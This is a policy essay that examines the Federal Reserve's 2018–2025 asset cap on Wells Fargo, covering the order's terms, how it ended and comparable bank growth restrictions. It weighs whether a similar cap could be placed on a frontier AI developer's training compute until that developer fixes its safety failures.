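# The Wells Fargo asset cap as a precedent for limiting the growth of AI developers

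## The Wells Fargo case and the argument drawn from it

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the assets of Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, at their level at the end of 2017. It imposed the cap after a series of scandals over the bank's treatment of its customers. Wells Fargo could continue doing business, but the Federal Reserve required it to fix its governance and risk management to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction before it would lift the cap, which it did in June 2025.

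The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because restricting a company's growth is a middle option between fining it and shutting it down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that their systems were improving too fast and that no laboratory could slow down alone. A regulator who shared that worry might want to stop one company from growing until it had fixed its safety failures, much as the Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo's growth.

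### From the sales goals to the end of the order

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff sales goals for accounts and other products, and some employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. The Los Angeles Times, which later covered the limit on the bank's growth in *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses*, first exposed the practice in 2013. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million over it. John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, resigned soon afterwards.

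After the settlement, the bank also admitted that it had charged auto-loan customers for car insurance they did not need and some mortgage borrowers improper fees. The abuses now spanned three lines of business, so one badly run sales force could not explain them all, as it might have explained the sham accounts. Michael Gibson, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, wrote to the bank's directors that their weak oversight had contributed materially to the harm. In the summer of 2017, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, to remove the bank's whole board.

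The Federal Reserve under Yellen imposed the cap on Friday 2 February 2018, the day before her term ended. In its statement that evening, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), it said that the bank had pursued growth without ensuring that it managed all its key risks. It therefore barred Wells Fargo from exceeding its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until its governance and controls had improved enough. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

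On 3 June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Wells Fargo had met the conditions for removing the cap, including a third-party review of its repairs. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it after a second review by a third party. The cap lasted seven years and four months, and the whole order lasted just over eight years.

### Bank supervision, assets and consent orders

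Wells Fargo & Company is a bank holding company, a company that owns or controls one or more banks. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, a review essay in American Affairs, explains that three federal agencies divide the supervision of American banking: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Comptroller of the Currency. The Comptroller supervises national banks, including Wells Fargo's main bank. The Federal Reserve supervises holding companies, so its order could cover the whole group.

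Besides enforcing fixed rules, supervisors read a bank's confidential papers, question its staff and decide, with considerable discretion, what the bank must change. Peter Conti-Brown, who teaches financial regulation at the Wharton School, describes supervision as risk management that the state and the bank share unequally. The bank controls the risks of its daily business, while the government, which has in effect guaranteed the financial system, controls the remaining risk.

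Examiners therefore look at how a bank manages risk before they look at the risks themselves. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve concentrates on whether a firm has strong processes for finding and handling its risks, and examines the firm's data on important questions or when it suspects that the firm has misled it. In 2014, teams of 15 to 20 staff worked exclusively on each of the eight largest holding companies. The condition for lifting Wells Fargo's asset cap fits this approach. The Federal Reserve wanted the bank's directors to hear of serious failures and act on them, which went beyond ending the sham accounts.

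The cap applied to total consolidated assets, which are everything a banking group owns or is owed, mainly loans, securities and cash, added up across its companies. Banks report this figure regularly, and American regulators already sort banks by it. For example, the Comptroller's guidelines on risk governance apply to banks with at least $50 billion in average total consolidated assets. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* reports that the agency has proposed raising this threshold to $700 billion. The Federal Reserve could therefore base the cap on a familiar figure that banks already had an accounting practice for calculating.

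A ceiling on assets also limits deposits, even though a deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer. If a company deposits $10 million, the bank's cash, and therefore its total assets, rise by $10 million. A bank at its ceiling must then sell or run down other assets, or turn the deposit away. In the first quarter of 2018, Wells Fargo pushed out $15 billion in deposits from other financial institutions, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, from the trade publication Risk.net.

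The cap was part of a consent order, a binding order that a regulator issues with the firm's agreement and without a trial. The Federal Reserve required every current director to sign it. Because Wells Fargo agreed, no court had to decide whether the Federal Reserve could impose the same cap on a bank that contested it.

### Frontier developers and training compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six of them in the United States. Training means adjusting the many internal numbers of a model, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well, and later until it does useful tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the main phase of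 training a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute resembles a bank's assets in that someone can count it. It measures what goes into a model, however, and the capability that comes out also depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

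### Who has compared AI developers with banks

Several writers have proposed bank supervision as a model for AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that a legislature bar companies from training a frontier model above a compute threshold unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could then demand information, delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to catch risks that build up across all developers at once.

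The closest comparison comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues. They report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed to bank supervision when he promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and they object that his plan leaves out what makes such supervision work. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, and they can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, up to freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a comparable power to stop training runs above a stated amount of compute. They also warn that strong powers are useless if supervisors never exercise them. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. In the Wells Fargo case, a supervisor did use a severe power and kept it in place for years, but neither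 Rosenbacke and colleagues nor Wills, in his essay, discusses the case.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token; a lower score is better. Developers would commit not to cross the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Like the Wells Fargo cap, the proposal sets a ceiling and a condition for lifting it, but it would bind every developer by agreement, whereas the Federal Reserve restricted one firm for its own failures.

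Nobody appears to have used the Wells Fargo cap in print to argue for capping an AI developer's growth. The argument below combines points from several writers, none of whom is responsible for the combined argument.

### The seven premises

The conclusion is that a regulator could usefully cap a frontier developer's compute or capability until the developer had fixed its safety failures. Drawing this conclusion from the Wells Fargo case requires roughly the following premises.

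1. The restriction bound the firm: without it, Wells Fargo would have grown more.
2. The restriction brought about the repair.
3. The costs of the restriction were acceptable.
4. Some authority could order the like for an AI developer.
5. An AI developer has a countable quantity whose limitation holds danger down.
6. Outsiders can judge whether the repair is done.
7. Capping one developer does not raise the danger from others.

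A growth restriction can work as pressure, by giving managers a reason to fix the problem faster, or as containment, by keeping the danger from growing while they fix it. Premise 2 matters most to the case for pressure, and premise 5 to the case for containment. Someone who rejects one of these premises can still use the other to defend a cap, but they would be defending a different policy.

The evidence for premise 1 is good, although the cap constrained Wells Fargo more at some times than at others. Risk.net's *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the assets of other large American banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely moved. The bank grew quickly after the cap was lifted. It had $2.15 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, about a tenth above the old ceiling, and in that year's last quarter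 it grew faster than any of the other seven American banks that regulators class as globally important, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. But more than five years into the cap, the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called it "not a material limitation" for the time being, given the state of deposits and loan demand, while adding that it had been one and would be again, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

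Premise 2 is harder to establish. The Federal Reserve found in 2025 that Wells Fargo had made substantial progress, so repairs took place under the cap, but the cap may not have caused them. The bank had also paid penalties, lost its chief executive and replaced directors, and the order that imposed the cap contained direct instructions to improve.

Premise 3 involves a value judgement as well as a calculation. When the order came out, Timothy Sloan, then chief executive, expected it to lower profits in 2018 by at most $400 million, less than 2% of the previous year's net income. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, later estimated that the bank had lost 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits because of the cap, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*. Neither figure includes customers' losses or gains, and a restriction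 on an AI developer would have different drawbacks, such as delaying useful systems.

Premise 4 moves the argument from banking to AI. The Federal Reserve already supervised Wells Fargo when the scandal broke, whereas much of the discussion about AI is still about which powers to create. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them, and cited banking among the industries that already work this way. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, then lifted them after informal negotiations. So the government can stop a product, at least briefly, but holding a company to a cap for years, with stated conditions for lifting it, would take firmer authority. The accord that six technology companies signed at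 the White House that September does not provide that authority because, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, it is voluntary, has no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervision.

Premise 5 requires a closer link between compute and danger than the Federal Reserve needed between assets and misconduct. A sham account with little or no money in it adds almost nothing to a balance sheet, so the bank could in principle have kept cheating its customers without growing. The cap stopped the bank from further outgrowing its controls and put pressure on its managers, but it did not directly limit the misconduct. If the worry is that an AI developer's next model will be more dangerous than its last, the capped quantity has to track that danger fairly closely. A fixed compute ceiling may not do so for long, because improved methods can produce a more capable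 model with the same amount of compute.

For premise 6, the bank's case offers a procedure in which outside reviewers assess the repair and the regulator then makes its own assessment. David Zaring, who teaches financial regulation and administrative law at the Wharton School, criticized the Federal Reserve's handling of the cap as "problematically untransparent" in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. Still, the reviewers could rely on settled ideas of sound bank management. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that finance has widely accepted measures of risk, while AI has no consensus on how to measure the safety of a model, and treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. The lack of consensus complicates a cap, because a developer needs to know what it must do to have the cap lifted.

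Premise 7 was hardly an issue at Wells Fargo. The bank's rivals grew while it did not, but the Federal Reserve was trying to stop Wells Fargo from mistreating its own customers, and another bank's growth did not make that worse. A dangerous AI model from any company can harm people who never dealt with that company. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a laboratory that voluntarily pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. A regulator's order would make the pause compulsory for that developer, but the other laboratories would still be free to continue.

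## What the order required and how it differed from other growth restrictions

The cap takes up one of the fourteen numbered paragraphs in the Federal Reserve's February 2018 *Order to Cease and Desist*. Five others specify what fixes Wells Fargo had to plan, who had to approve the plans, who would check the results and how often the bank had to report.

### The legal basis and the bank's consent

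The Federal Reserve issued the order under section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section, as given in the Federal Reserve's *Section 8—Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, lets an agency act when it believes that a bank is engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice" or is breaking a law, a rule or a written agreement. The agency serves the bank with a notice of charges and normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later. If the hearing establishes the charges, the agency may order the bank to stop the practice and correct the resulting conditions. Section 8(b)(6) allows the agency, as part of the correction, to make the bank repay customers, dispose of loans or hire qualified managers, and to "restrict the growth of the institution". Section 8(b)(3) extends these powers to bank holding companies, and only the Federal Reserve may use them against the holding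 company itself.

The Federal Reserve already had the power to cap Wells Fargo's assets, but Reuters (2026) described the cap as the first penalty of its kind from the central bank.

In consenting to the order, Wells Fargo waived the notice of charges, the hearing, judicial review and any other challenge to its terms. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, news reports named Jerome Powell as the top official overseeing the negotiations. Powell voted for the order and took over from Yellen as chair within days, so the bank could not expect the change of leadership to soften it. Paul, Weiss also pointed out that the Federal Reserve announced the replacement of four directors on the same day, but the order did not require it.

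If the bank had refused, the Federal Reserve would have had to prove its charges at a hearing, and its order would have taken effect 30 days after service. Section 8(c) allows a temporary order that can include the same growth restriction and takes effect at once. But the agency may use it only if the practice is likely to cause insolvency, drain the bank's assets or earnings, weaken its condition or otherwise harm depositors before the hearing is over. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside. On the day of the 2018 order, Wells Fargo (2018) said that the matter had nothing to do with its financial condition, and the order alleges no financial weakness, so a temporary order would probably have been hard to defend. The cap could start quickly because the bank agreed to it, and a regulator could not count on the same speed if a firm resisted.

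### The two plans and the two reviews

The order gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit two written plans to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the regional Reserve Bank that dealt with the company.

One plan had to explain how the board of directors would keep the bank's strategy within its capacity to manage risk and hold senior managers to account. The directors also had to make sure the bank had an independent risk-management function with enough staff and authority. The people overseeing compliance and operational risk needed their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and the board, separate from the businesses they monitored. Breaking the rules had to have consequences for pay. These demands match the failure behind the scandals, in which the sales business set the goals and serious problems did not reach the directors.

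The other plan covered compliance and operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems. Wells Fargo had to test whether its controls worked in practice, set up early-warning indicators, and find a sound method of forecasting its operational losses under stress. It also had to review how all its companies compensated customers they had harmed.

The order limited Wells Fargo's assets to an exact dollar amount, but it set no numerical targets for the improvements needed to lift the cap. It required an "effective" risk function and "comprehensive" reporting without specifying a permitted number of unauthorised accounts or unresolved complaints, so whether the bank had done enough was a matter of judgement.

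Once the San Francisco Fed accepted a plan, Wells Fargo had ten days to adopt it and could not change it without permission. Each plan needed a deadline for every component. The directors had to send a progress report within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

The order also required two reviews by outside experts. Wells Fargo would hire the experts, but the San Francisco Fed had to find them acceptable and approve the scope of their work beforehand. The first review, which the bank had to complete by 30 September 2018, would examine the improvements it had made under the two plans. The second would follow once those improvements had become part of ordinary business, and would assess whether they worked and would last. The results of each review had to reach the Federal Reserve within 30 days of its completion. If the San Francisco Fed was dissatisfied with the results, it could order more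 reviews with the agreement of the Federal Reserve's director of supervision.

On this timetable, the bank would submit its plans in early April 2018 and the initial review would finish by the end of September, so the cap could have been lifted in about eight months, but the bank took years longer. Under the order, the San Francisco Fed could extend any deadline at its sole discretion, but doing so also extended the cap.

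### How to count to the ceiling

Paragraph 5(a) contains the cap. At the end of each quarter, Wells Fargo had to take its average total consolidated assets for that quarter and for the quarter before, and average the two. It could not take any action that would push the result above its total consolidated assets on 31 December 2017. If A(t) is the average for the current quarter, A(t−1) the average for the previous quarter and B the baseline of about $1.95 trillion, the rule is

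[A(t) + A(t−1)] / 2 ≤ B.

If the bank averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter and $1.96 trillion in the next, its two-quarter average would be $1.945 trillion. It would pass, even though its average for the second of those quarters was above the baseline. If the quarterly averages were $1.94 trillion and $1.97 trillion, the two-quarter average would be $1.955 trillion and the bank would fail.

Rearranging the rule gives the room left for the current quarter:

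A(t) ≤ 2B − A(t−1).

The bank could exceed the baseline in one quarter, but it had to make up for the excess in the next. For example, after a quarter at $1.96 trillion, it had to come down to $1.94 trillion or less. After a quarter at $1.93 trillion, it could go as high as $1.97 trillion.

The baseline is a single day's balance from the report that holding companies file with the Federal Reserve, while the figures compared with it come from that report's schedule of quarterly averages. The rule then averages those quarterly figures, which limits the effect of brief surges in assets. If a customer deposited $50 billion at the bank for 9 days of a 90-day quarter, the quarter's average would rise by $5 billion and the tested figure by only $2.5 billion. The averaging also makes the rule hard to evade, because selling assets on the last day of the quarter and buying them back the next morning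 would hardly change the result.

The first test fell on 30 June 2018, at the end of the first full quarter after the order, but it included the average for January to March. This helps explain why Wells Fargo was pushing out deposits within weeks of signing.

The baseline for the cap predated the order by about a month, so Wells Fargo could not raise the cap by growing in the days before it signed. The order also fixed the baseline in dollars, with no adjustment for inflation or economic growth. Such a cap tightens over time because inflation raises the dollar value of the same amount of business.

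Because the cap limited total assets, a billion dollars of government bonds used up as much room as a billion dollars of risky loans. The bank could therefore have become riskier without growing, though separate capital rules are meant to deal with that. Managing other people's investments for a fee adds little to a balance sheet, so Wells Fargo could expand that business under the cap. The cap covered the whole group, so moving loans between subsidiaries freed no room, and the bank had to sell them to an outsider instead.

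Paragraph 5(a) also allowed the San Francisco Fed to approve an excess over the cap, in advance and in writing, if the director of supervision agreed.

### How the cap could end

Paragraph 5(b) set four conditions for lifting the cap:

1. Wells Fargo submits the two plans.
2. The San Francisco Fed and the director of supervision notify it in writing that the plans are acceptable.
3. Wells Fargo adopts and implements the plans, and completes the initial review to the satisfaction of the San Francisco Fed, with the director's agreement.
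4. The San Francisco Fed, again with the director's agreement, notifies it in writing that it has met all the conditions.

The bank could meet the first condition by itself, but the other three needed a favourable decision from its supervisors. The order set no deadline for those decisions and no expiry date for the cap, so the cap would stay in place if the supervisors did nothing. The bank had waived judicial review, so it had little recourse if it thought they were taking too long.

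The second review was not a condition for lifting the cap. Wells Fargo's own summary of the order placed that review after the cap's removal, and the rest of the order could remain in force in the meantime. The cap could therefore end once outsiders had confirmed that the repairs were in place, while proof that they worked and would last could come later. This is why the order ended nine months after the cap did. This sequence lets the firm grow again without waiting for years of evidence. The drawback is that the firm loses its strongest incentive and resumes growing before anyone has shown that the repairs will last.

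Under paragraph 5(c), if Wells Fargo did not make satisfactory progress, the Federal Reserve could impose additional restrictions or take any other action the law allowed. The paragraph did not specify when the Federal Reserve would act or which restrictions it would impose. The only certain consequence of delay was therefore more time under the same cap, and anything worse required a new decision by the Federal Reserve.

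### The exemption for pandemic lending

The cap caused an unforeseen problem in the spring of 2020. Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses hurt by the coronavirus pandemic. Each loan added to a bank's assets. Within days of the program's start, Wells Fargo announced that it had reached the $10 billion of applications it could accept, a limit that Price, reporting for Reuters, attributed to the asset cap. That sum was about half of one percent of the ceiling. Demand was much larger, and Scharf, the chief executive, cited more than 170,000 expressions of interest from customers in the first two days, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Fed allows Wells to expand lending past cap limits* (2020).

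On 8 April 2020, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* added paragraph 5(d), which let Wells Fargo exclude Paycheck Protection Program loans from the asset total measured against the cap. The bank could also exclude loans under the Main Street program, the Federal Reserve's own scheme for small and medium-sized businesses, once it and the Federal Reserve had agreed in writing on how to treat the proceeds. The baseline did not change. If the bank's two-quarter average had been $1.96 trillion, for example, including $20 billion of exempt loans, the figure compared with the baseline would have been $1.94 trillion.

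For every quarter in which Wells Fargo excluded Paycheck Protection loans from the cap, it had to give the processing fees from those loans, within 45 days, to the US Treasury or to a non-profit organisation that supported small businesses and was acceptable to the San Francisco Fed. The bank could thus serve its customers without profiting from the exemption. The Federal Reserve (2020) called the change temporary and narrow, and said that it would last only as long as the two programs were active. The amendment also stated that Wells Fargo had still not met the conditions for lifting the cap.

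Senator Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the bank could have made room for small businesses by giving up other, riskier business. He was right that the order allowed this. It did not stop Wells Fargo from making these loans, as Scharf acknowledged, and the bank had decided for itself to make room for $10 billion. But the Federal Reserve had no quick way to force the bank to cut something else, and small firms needed the money that month. A regulator that caps only a total lets the firm decide what fits under it. If the firm's choice hurts people the regulator wants to protect, the regulator may have to make an exception.

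### Fines, bans, forced shrinkage and closure

The 2018 order capped Wells Fargo's assets but did not fine the bank. A fine is a known sum for past conduct, and the matter is closed once the bank has paid, as with the $185 million settlement of 2016. Nobody could know in advance how much profit Wells Fargo would lose under the cap, because that depended on how much the bank would otherwise have grown and how long it took to fix its problems.

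Section 8(b)(7) also lets an agency limit particular activities, in which case the regulator chooses what to restrict. The asset cap left that choice to Wells Fargo, which could have opened a new line of business as long as its total assets stayed under the cap. The cap suited a case in which the misconduct had spread across several businesses and the Federal Reserve blamed the management of the whole firm.

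The cap also did not require the bank to shrink, except to reverse any growth since the end of 2017. Wells Fargo had to sell or turn away business only when new business would put it over the cap. An order to reduce assets is harsher because the bank must sell to buyers who know it has to sell, and borrowers and depositors may have to find another bank.

The most severe measures close a bank. The FDIC can terminate a bank's deposit insurance under section 8(a), after notices and a hearing, and existing deposits then stay insured for between six months and two years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can put a national bank into receivership, and its staff manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), lists wilful violation of a cease-and-desist order as one of the grounds. Wells Fargo stayed open under the cap. At the time it served one in three American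 households, and a regulator would hesitate to close such a bank because the customers it had set out to protect would be among the first to suffer.

### Growth restrictions already in American banking law

Congress had written growth restrictions into banking law long before 2018. The best known is part of prompt corrective action, a set of measures that apply when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors or the public insurance fund have to.

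Under section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank that falls below any required minimum of capital is undercapitalised. Its average total assets in any quarter may then not exceed its average in the quarter before unless it meets three conditions. Its supervisor must have accepted a plan for restoring its capital, the growth must be consistent with that plan, and its ratio of tangible equity to assets must be rising fast enough to make it adequately capitalised within a reasonable time.

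This limit follows automatically from the bank's capital figures, without any official having to impose it. The OCC's manual therefore treats such restrictions as taking effect by operation of law and excludes them from its definition of enforcement actions. The bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to act on it, a deadline that Wells Fargo's supervisors did not have.

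An undercapitalised bank's ceiling also moves. If the bank averages $100 billion in assets one quarter and $97 billion the next, its limit for the following quarter is $97 billion, and it cannot return to $100 billion without an accepted plan. Wells Fargo could shrink and regrow freely because its baseline never changed.

The larger difference is that growth without new capital directly increases the danger at a thinly capitalized bank. If a bank with $4 billion of equity and $100 billion of assets grows to $110 billion without raising more equity, its ratio of equity to assets falls from 4% to about 3.6%, and a smaller percentage loss on its assets will wipe it out. The law is meant to prevent this, so the growth restriction contains the danger itself. At Wells Fargo, the number of sham accounts had no such arithmetical connection to the size of the balance sheet.

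If the bank is significantly undercapitalised, or fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, its supervisor must take at least one stronger measure from a list that includes a tighter limit on growth and an order to reduce total assets. Congress later used almost the same language about quarterly growth in section 4615 of the U.S. Code, which applies to "regulated entities", including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

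A less familiar provision comes much closer to the Wells Fargo order, because it allows regulators to freeze a bank's growth until the bank fixes problems in its management, even if it has enough capital. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards for safety and soundness*, which Congress enacted in 1991, the banking agencies set standards for how banks run themselves, on matters such as internal controls, pay and asset growth. A bank that falls short may have to submit a plan to correct the deficiency. If it fails to submit an acceptable plan, or fails in any material respect to carry one out, the agency must order it to correct the deficiency. Until the bank has done so, the agency may also prohibit its average total assets from rising from one quarter to the next.

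The Federal Reserve could not have used this provision against Wells Fargo & Company, a holding company, because it applies to insured banks and Congress removed holding companies from it in 1994. The 1991 provision also gives a bank the chance to submit a plan and carry it out first, and the bank risks a freeze only if it fails to do so. Wells Fargo came under its cap on the day it signed the order, before it had written either of the plans. The reason given in the order was that the Federal Reserve had already identified deficiencies in the bank's risk management that the bank had not fully corrected.

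The statute is stricter with banks that have grown quickly. If a bank underwent "extraordinary growth" in the 18 months before it first failed a standard, fails to produce or carry out its plan, and has not corrected the deficiency, the agency must impose at least one of three restrictions: a limit on asset growth, a higher ratio of equity to assets, or a limit on the interest it pays to depositors. The same rule applies to banks that opened or changed hands in the previous two years.

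### The OCC's policy on persistent weaknesses

In May 2023, five years into the cap, the OCC made a similar idea a general policy for banks that kept failing to fix their problems. It added Appendix C, which was aimed mainly at large and complex banks, to its enforcement manual, PPM 5310-3. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that a bank could count as having "persistent weaknesses" if its overall or management rating had been 3 or worse for more than three years, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. A bank could also qualify by failing to meet all of a formal order's requirements on time, or by receiving several enforcement actions within three years.

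The OCC adopted a presumption in favour of increasingly severe action against such banks, according to Law360's *New OCC Bank Policy May Be An Enforcement Warning*. The OCC (2023) listed initial measures such as demands for more capital and limits on growth, new business or dividends. The agency could go further and require a bank to reduce its assets, sell subsidiaries or leave a market. A growth restriction was therefore an intermediate measure, and a bank that remained under one for too long could expect a more severe one. Paragraph 5(c) of the Wells Fargo order had hinted at similar escalation without describing the next step.

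That policy is no longer in force, because the OCC (2026) replaced the manual and deleted Appendix C on 27 August 2026. The same day, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase in section 8 that many orders rely on. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026) calls this the first formal definition of the term for the two agencies' supervision and enforcement. To meet the definition, a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

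An order like the one against Wells Fargo would be harder to write under these rules, partly because the sham accounts did more obvious harm to customers than to the bank's balance sheet. An agency could still base an order on the laws the bank broke, since a violation of law remains a separate ground. But the new manual also tells OCC staff to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and to avoid corrective actions that put process above substance, and the 2018 order consists very largely of process requirements. Orders have also become easier to end, because the OCC will now end one when the bank is in "substantial compliance", even if minor requirements are unfinished.

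The rule and the manual do not cover the Federal Reserve, and the OCC has kept the right to take any legally supportable action at any time. The statute has not changed either, so growth restrictions remain available. However, two of the three federal agencies are now less willing to impose them on a bank that is financially sound but badly run.

### TD Bank

The closest successor to the Wells Fargo cap predates this change. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, pleaded guilty to crimes arising from weak controls against money laundering. The same day, the OCC issued consent orders barring the group's two American banks from growing beyond their combined total assets on 30 September 2024, about $434 billion.

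The OCC borrowed the main features of the 2018 order: a consent order, a ceiling on total assets and a baseline just before the date of signing. It added a penalty for delay. If TD's banks did not complete the required repairs on time, the OCC could make them cut their total assets by up to 7%, and again for each further year they fell short. A first cut of 7% would come to about $30 billion. The OCC could waive the penalty, but TD's managers knew from the start what penalty they might face for missing a deadline, whereas Wells Fargo's managers knew only that the cap would continue and that the Federal Reserve might take some other action.

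The possible cuts put more pressure on the bank to fix its controls, and they also help limit the harm if the bank is late. Weak controls against money laundering do more damage when more customers and payments pass through them, so a smaller bank gives criminals less opportunity to launder money. Total assets are only a rough guide to the volume of payments, though.

The TD cap covers less of its corporate group than the Wells Fargo cap did. It applies only to TD's American banks, so the parent company in Toronto can still grow in Canada and elsewhere. That scope is reasonable for a failure in the American banks' own controls, but it would work poorly for a firm that could move the troublesome activity to an affiliate abroad.

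### HDFC Bank and Kotak Mahindra Bank

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and main bank supervisor, has restricted growth in another way, in response to technology failures. HDFC Bank, India's largest private-sector bank, suffered repeated breakdowns of its online and mobile banking over two years, including one in November 2020 after a power failure at its main data centre. In December 2020 the RBI told the bank to stop launching new digital business and signing up new credit-card customers. It also told the bank's board to examine the lapses and establish who was accountable. Existing customers kept their cards and accounts. The RBI let the bank issue new cards again in August 2021 and lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2022.

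In April 2024 the RBI took similar action against Kotak Mahindra Bank, another large private lender. Its examiners had found serious deficiencies two years running in areas such as system access, software updates, data security and disaster recovery, and had judged the bank's corrections inadequate. The RBI ordered the bank to stop taking on new customers through its website and app and issuing new credit cards. It would review the restrictions after the bank had commissioned an external audit with the RBI's approval and fixed whatever the auditors and the RBI's own inspectors found. The RBI lifted the restrictions in February 2025.

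The RBI barred both Indian banks from particular ways of growing but did not cap their size. Both could still gather deposits and make loans through their branches. The RBI aimed the bans at the part of the business that was failing. In Kotak's case, it explained that a rapid rise in digital transactions, including credit card transactions, was putting more load on systems that were already weak. Stopping online sign-ups and new cards directly slowed the growth of that load.

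The narrower target also let the RBI lift its restrictions on HDFC Bank in stages, first on credit cards and seven months later on new digital products. The Federal Reserve could not lift the Wells Fargo cap activity by activity, because it applied to total assets. It could have raised the cap gradually as the repairs advanced, but the order did not provide for that, and apart from the pandemic loans the cap stayed at its original level until it ended.

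## Whether the restriction repaired the bank

On the evening the Federal Reserve announced the cap, Timothy Sloan told analysts that Wells Fargo might meet the Fed's demands by 30 September 2018, the deadline for the first outside review. The bank did not deliver that review until September 2024. The record of those six years is the best public evidence on whether the cap caused the repair.

### Three years to an acceptable plan

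Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from confidential supervisory letters that Congress obtained. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, quotes them at length.

Wells Fargo submitted its two plans on 3 April 2018. Federal Reserve staff had been meeting the bank's managers weekly, answering their questions and commenting on drafts. The staff wanted the plans to identify the root causes of the failures, explain how each new programme would work, and say who was responsible for each step. On 7 May they rejected the plans as so "materially incomplete" that they could not judge whether the plans were adequate. Among other gaps, the bank had not dealt fully with operational risk, one of the main subjects of the order.

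That month, Sloan told investors that the bank had received "very detailed feedback" and now expected the cap to last into the first part of 2019, as American Banker later reported.

After two extensions, the bank submitted revised plans on 31 October. The Federal Reserve found parts of them acceptable but rejected the submission as a whole on 11 March 2019. Its staff complained of errors throughout, including "illogical timeframes", and warned that a third failure could lead to additional action.

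Press accounts give different dates. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the Federal Reserve rejected parts of the plan in the summer of 2018. *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020), a Bloomberg story published by InvestmentNews, put the first rejection "almost two years" before August 2020. Both relied on unnamed sources, so the dates in the letters are more reliable.

The day after the second rejection, Sloan told the House committee that the bank had made the board governance improvements the Federal Reserve wanted. The OCC responded publicly that it was still disappointed with the bank's performance under the OCC's own orders. Sloan announced his departure later that month. The bank had already pushed its forecast for the end of the cap past 2019, and in April it stopped giving a forecast.

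Charlie Scharf, formerly head of retail banking at JPMorgan Chase and chief executive of Visa, took over in October 2019. The bank missed another deadline in April 2020, but in September it submitted a plan thousands of pages long, according to Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve accepted it in February 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The bank had taken three years to produce an acceptable version of the plans, which the order had required within 60 days.

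### Penalties while the repairs went on

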